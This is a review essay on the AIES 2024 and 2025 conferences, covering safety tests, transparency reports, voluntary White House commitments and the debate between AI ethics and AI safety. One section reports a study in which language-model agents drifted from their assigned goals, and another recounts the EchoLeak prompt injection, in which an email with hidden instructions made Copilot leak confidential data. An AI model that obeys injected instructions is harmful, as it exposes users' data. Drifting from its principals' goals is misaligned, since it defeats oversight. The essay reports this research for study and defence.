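Red teams search for unknown problems, but developers also need repeatable tests for known ones. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Maribeth Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 such tests. Most were written for text, and few covered images, audio or video. Several known social and ethical risks had hardly any tests. Most tests also examined a model in isolation, although the harm often depends on who uses it and where. For example, a medical answer that a doctor would recognise as incomplete could mislead a patient.

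The authors worked at an AI company, but their definition of "safety" included discrimination and misinformation, which are central concerns of the AI ethics community. The paper was not mainly about loss of control over AI, which some readers may expect from the word "safety". The count of 200 is now out of date because developers have since written many more tests, especially for agents.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a poster paper by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposed that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) report safety-critical information, including test findings, to governments, other developers and civil society. Officials can't write sensible rules for a danger they don't know about, and one company's discovery may apply to its competitors' models too. Some of this information is commercially valuable, and some could help an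 attacker, so the level of detail would depend on the recipient. The proposal's weakness is incentives, because a company that reports an alarming capability invites bad publicity and regulation, while a less careful competitor that never looked for one has nothing to report.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed that foundation model developers publish regular reports, as social media companies do. Those companies began reporting on matters such as content removal after outsiders had documented harms on their platforms. Their reports are hard to compare because each company largely decides what to include. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted all developers to use a standard form, with the contents specified by someone other than the developer. They drew on 100 indicators, on topics including training data, labour and computing power,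 and checked how much of the same information six government policies already covered. Where the policies' requirements overlap, one report could serve several regulators.

The two proposals would work best together. A public report lets independent researchers check a company's statements, but it should not include details of how a model might help to make a pathogen. Voluntary publication has not gone well so far. Developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in May 2024 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and several of his co-authors also produce. The average was about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers had revised the criteria in between.

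### Two communities on one programme

The reporting paper was written by people who had seldom published together at earlier editions of the conference. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is close to the AI safety community, and Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at MIT who warns about engineered pandemics, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. The transparency paper was written mostly by academics at Stanford and Princeton, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe.

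AIES's list of San Jose talks has forty titles, which can be counted by the same rule as the other editions'. Thirteen (33%) mention generative AI or language models, compared with 12% in the Montreal sample. Four (10%) mention safety or alignment. Three of those are about whose values a model should follow, including one by the programme co-chair Kush Varshney on "decolonial" alignment, and the fourth is the review of safety tests. No title mentions catastrophic or existential risk, although Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether frontier AI needs an approval system like the one for medicines. The count leaves out the posters, which made up almost three quarters of the programme and included Kolt's paper.

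One of those posters, *Views on AI Aren't Binary – They're Plural*, was about the split itself. dblp's *AIES 2024* (2024) lists it as an extended abstract by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas. In the longer version, they argued that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are overlapping communities, and that describing them as two opposed camps helps create conflict between them. They also suggested ways for individuals to avoid making the conflict worse. The warning is fair, but people would still disagree over which risks deserve money and political attention, however the communities were described.

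Some researchers were already moving between the two communities. The San Jose programme committee included David Krueger and Alan Chan, who both work on AI safety. The day after AIES closed, the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), a safety meeting, began elsewhere in northern California. Its speakers included Shayne Longpre, a co-author of the transparency paper, who proposed legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh spoke there about alignment when people hold different values. She had co-written two of the San Jose papers and had asked the two communities to talk to each other in Montreal.

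## Madrid 2025: agents, voluntary commitments and the dispute over safety

The eighth AIES met at IE University in Madrid from 20 to 22 October 2025. It was the first to be held in continental Europe.

The organisers tried a new format in four "discussion sessions". The speakers gave their talks one after another, discussed their common themes and then took questions from the audience. Petter Ericson, who presented a paper on AI policy and corporate power, called the format "really useful" in a post included in AIhub's *#AIES2025 social media round-up* (2025).

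AIhub's *Reflections from #AIES2025* (2026) describes one of these sessions, on language models, patients and human rights. Joshua Skorburg reported that AI tools for writing clinical notes don't speed up doctors' work, and argued that researchers should ask whether a tool works before considering its privacy or bias. Two other speakers showed how little control people have over medical data once it has been shared. Rawisara Lohanimit and her colleagues had found pregnancy ultrasounds, with names and locations, in LAION-400M, a public image dataset. Ria Vinod wanted a special legal status for genetic data, partly because a relative's data can identify someone who never shared their own.

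### Violence against women, and rules beyond Brussels

Miriam Fernandez, a professor of responsible AI at the Open University in Britain, gave the first keynote. According to the abstract in AIES's *Program Guide* (2025), she spoke about technology-enabled violence against women and girls, including harassment, stalking and deepfake pornography. She traced it to social media, generative AI and internet-connected devices, and discussed why technical and legal protection has fallen short. Much of this harm comes from products that work as intended. An image generator that makes a fake nude of a classmate is doing what its user wants, so making AI more obedient to users would not prevent this. A poster by Princessa Cintaqia and colleagues called on researchers to stop using intimate images without consent.

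The policy panel was called "Beyond the Brussels Effect". The Brussels effect is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because that is simpler than making a separate product for Europe. The programme contrasted market-driven self-regulation with state oversight, and experts' risk frameworks with approaches based on rights and public participation. The chair, Theodore Lechterman, and the three speakers with printed biographies all worked in Europe, not in the United States or China, the EU's main rivals in setting the rules. Those speakers were Maria Eriksson of the European Commission's research centre, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich. A second panel, on teaching AI ethics, continued the discussion from San Jose, again with Emanuelle Burton.

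### The best papers

AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AIES2025 best paper award winners!* (2025) lists four winners:

- *When in Doubt, Cascade*, by Manish Nagireddy and colleagues, is about guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's output. Their early bias detector had trouble telling text that expresses a prejudice from text that only mentions one, so they generated more than 300,000 contrasting examples to train a better one.
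- *Measuring What Matters*, by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, sorts nearly 800 measures of AI's ethical and social effects. Most concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and look only at the model or its output.
- *Govern With, Not For*, by Jingjin Li and colleagues, reports what people who stutter in the United States and China want from those who collect recordings of their speech.
- *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, by Ting-an Lin and Linus Ta-Lun Huang, is a work of philosophy.

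In *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, Lin and Huang (2025) borrowed their central term from the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner. An oppressive thing is a physical object that fits an existing system of oppression and helps to maintain it. Lin and Huang extended the idea to software. An AI system can present one group as normal through its content, as when an image generator draws every surgeon as a man; through its performance, as when a speech recogniser works best for one accent; or through its style, as when a voice assistant speaks only in that accent.

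Fairness research has mostly focused on content that demeans people or repeats stereotypes. Lin and Huang argued that subtler harms can matter as much, and that a system can be oppressive even when it benefits the group it affects. For example, a writing tool might help an immigrant get a job by removing every trace of their dialect, but also strengthen the expectation that applicants should sound alike. The effect is worse because many products rely on the same few models, people assume their output is neutral, and their use is growing. Correcting unfair outputs would therefore not be enough, so they also wanted to change who has power over design and deployment.

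But almost any popular product fits some prevailing norm. Lin and Huang accept that oppressiveness comes in degrees, but a developer would still need to know what degree is unacceptable.

### An agent's goal under pressure

No paper title in the Madrid programme mentions catastrophic or existential risk, which was the subject of two papers in Oxford. Several posters still dealt with problems that AI safety researchers study, and the organisers gave posters the same standing as talks.

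In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents drift away from their goal during a long task. The paper came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They put each agent in charge of a simulated investment fund and used its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio.

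They then tried to draw the agent away from its goal. In some runs, it received news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders for 30 simulated quarters, but never a direct order to change its goal. In others, it had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later, then notice when to switch back. A third set of runs combined both conditions.

The main score compares the agent's spending with and without these influences. Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run, and φ_e the share in the test run. Then:

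drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. A separate score covers inaction, which means failing to sell the unsuitable stocks left over from the detour. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each test.

All four models drifted to some degree. Under pressure alone, with a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. In the profit case, the two stronger models drifted more than the two smaller ones. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift a lot, but not after a detour. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes),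 except that it left a few unsuitable stocks unsold.

Some of the drift under pressure may have been sensible. A fund manager who keeps hearing that stakeholders want lower emissions has reason to reconsider, and the plain prompt didn't rule that out. The failures after a detour are harder to excuse because the prompt was explicit in those cases.

Arike and colleagues suspected that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the detour with one meaningless message of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose as the random text got longer. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that copies random text can't trade and gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal. The team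 called the evidence only suggestive.

They also warned against using their simulation to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reused their code with newer models and reported that an agent can inherit drift from its context. The original study had a hint of this. After a detour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases always matched its goal when it continued its own history, but some did not when it continued a history produced by GPT-4o mini. The problem matters more now that agents often take over each other's unfinished work.

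### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including red-teaming, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Lawrence, Cui and Ho had used much the same method to examine US federal agencies in their Montreal paper.

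The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap may exist because the commitments suit companies that build large models better than companies that mostly use them.

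The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The average is given as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but the higher figure can't be right because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators. The highest average, 92% for watermarking and tracing audio and images, overstates the industry's performance because half the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically.

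These scores measure only what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company may have kept the others without saying so. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

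Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on vague wording. Companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for instance, without agreeing on what would count. The researchers wanted future commitments to be precise, to fit the companies that sign them and to require published evidence. The EU's AI Act has since made several comparable duties compulsory for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, whereas companies face no fines for breaking their promises to the White House.

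### Investigating an agent's mistakes

In 2025, researchers found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders still don't know exactly why Copilot followed the instructions.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) used this case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to illustrate a method for tracing the causes of such incidents. They adapted the method from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single one.

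| Kind of cause | What it covers | Open question about EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions, and the code that links the model to its tools | Why did that code not filter the email or block the reply? |
| Context | The task, the tools, and the information the agent encounters | What kinds of email would set off the failure? |
| Cognitive error | A visible failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Did the model mistake the hidden text for a user's request, or recognise an attack and comply anyway? |

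The last question shows why the distinction is useful. A model that can't recognise an attack needs a different remedy from one that recognises it but obeys anyway. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

To answer such questions, investigators need logs of what the agent read and did, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools it used. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include this information. Ezell and colleagues proposed that incident reports contain edited logs, and that developers keep the full logs for a set period, and longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. Full logs would contain much private information, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. A model's written reasoning may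 also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues offered a framework and one worked example, so it is not yet known whether different investigators using the framework would reach the same diagnosis.

Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues also presented a design for an incident reporting system, and two of the four talks in the session on risk management were about incidents. Progress since then has been slow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and still lists as unsettled what incident reports are for and therefore what information they need. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so European officials may have to settle these questions in practice before researchers do.

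### From ethics to safety

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, gave the closing keynote, "The Future of AI Ethics". She had led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

Ruttkamp-Bloem argued that until about 2020, AI ethics mostly produced documents full of abstract principles, with little advice on applying them. Around 2021, she said, people realised that most of these documents had achieved almost nothing, and they turned from the "what" of ethics to the "how". This technical turn changed the vocabulary of responsible AI from "ethics" to "safety" and from "harm" to "risk". The change worried her, and she thought AI ethics might drop out of the debate. She wanted the field to return to the "why", and to work out the conditions under which societies can thrive with AI instead of concentrating on regulating the technology.

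She linked her worry to the "AI power paradox". The phrase probably comes from a 2023 essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who argued that AI was shifting power from governments to technology companies. If they were right, a debate about acceptable risk could easily overlook who holds that power.

Others had noticed the change earlier. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that Vice President Kamala Harris had spoken about present harms to individuals and communities but still tied policy to "safe AI". Some people on the safety side were uneasy too. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked people to name the danger they meant, such as deepfakes, instead of calling everything safety.

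A poster shown a few hours before the keynote gives a way to test her claim. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) started from the traditional engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argued that in AI the meaning of "safe" has widened to cover both new kinds of harm, notably systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder harm, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing. For example, the British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its concerns.

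Ruttkamp-Bloem was right about the change in vocabulary, but many of the subjects of AI ethics continued under the new name. Fearnley and Habli saw advantages in this, including more complete risk assessments, and disadvantages, including disputes over the field's purpose. They declined to say whether the change was good overall. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) described growing pressure from governments and researchers to widen the definition in this way.

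Safety researchers could reply that nothing has been lost. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that restricting it to future catastrophes is arbitrary. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), the longer version of the San Jose poster, similarly separates the general idea of AI safety from particular versions that critics find objectionable. There is also good reason to talk about risk as well as harm, because research on preventing an engineered pandemic has to be done before one happens. The technical turn also answered a real problem, since the White House commitments show how easily companies can make promises that nobody can check.

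This reply is convincing about subjects but less so about priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended a wide definition, and they acknowledged that many safety researchers and organisations use a narrower one. A wide definition can also be narrowed later. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, which is an ethical question whatever the field is called.

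### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to select 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. Of these, 535 came from AIES, all from before the Madrid edition.

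They labelled authors "safety" or "ethics" if all the keyword matches in their papers came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. By their measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

The separation is probably real, but less clean than the headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were "mixed", meaning they had used terms from both lists. Ethics authors were also harder to connect with one another (15.0%) than with safety authors, which suggests that ethics research is scattered in general, not just cut off from safety. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so a paper on explaining a bank's loan decisions could count as safety research. Co-authorship also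 doesn't show whether researchers read or argue with each other's work.

The results pool all twelve conferences, so they don't show whether AIES authors cross the divide more often than others. Roytburg and Miller recommended that conferences have mixed panels review the work of both communities, much as AIES already does.
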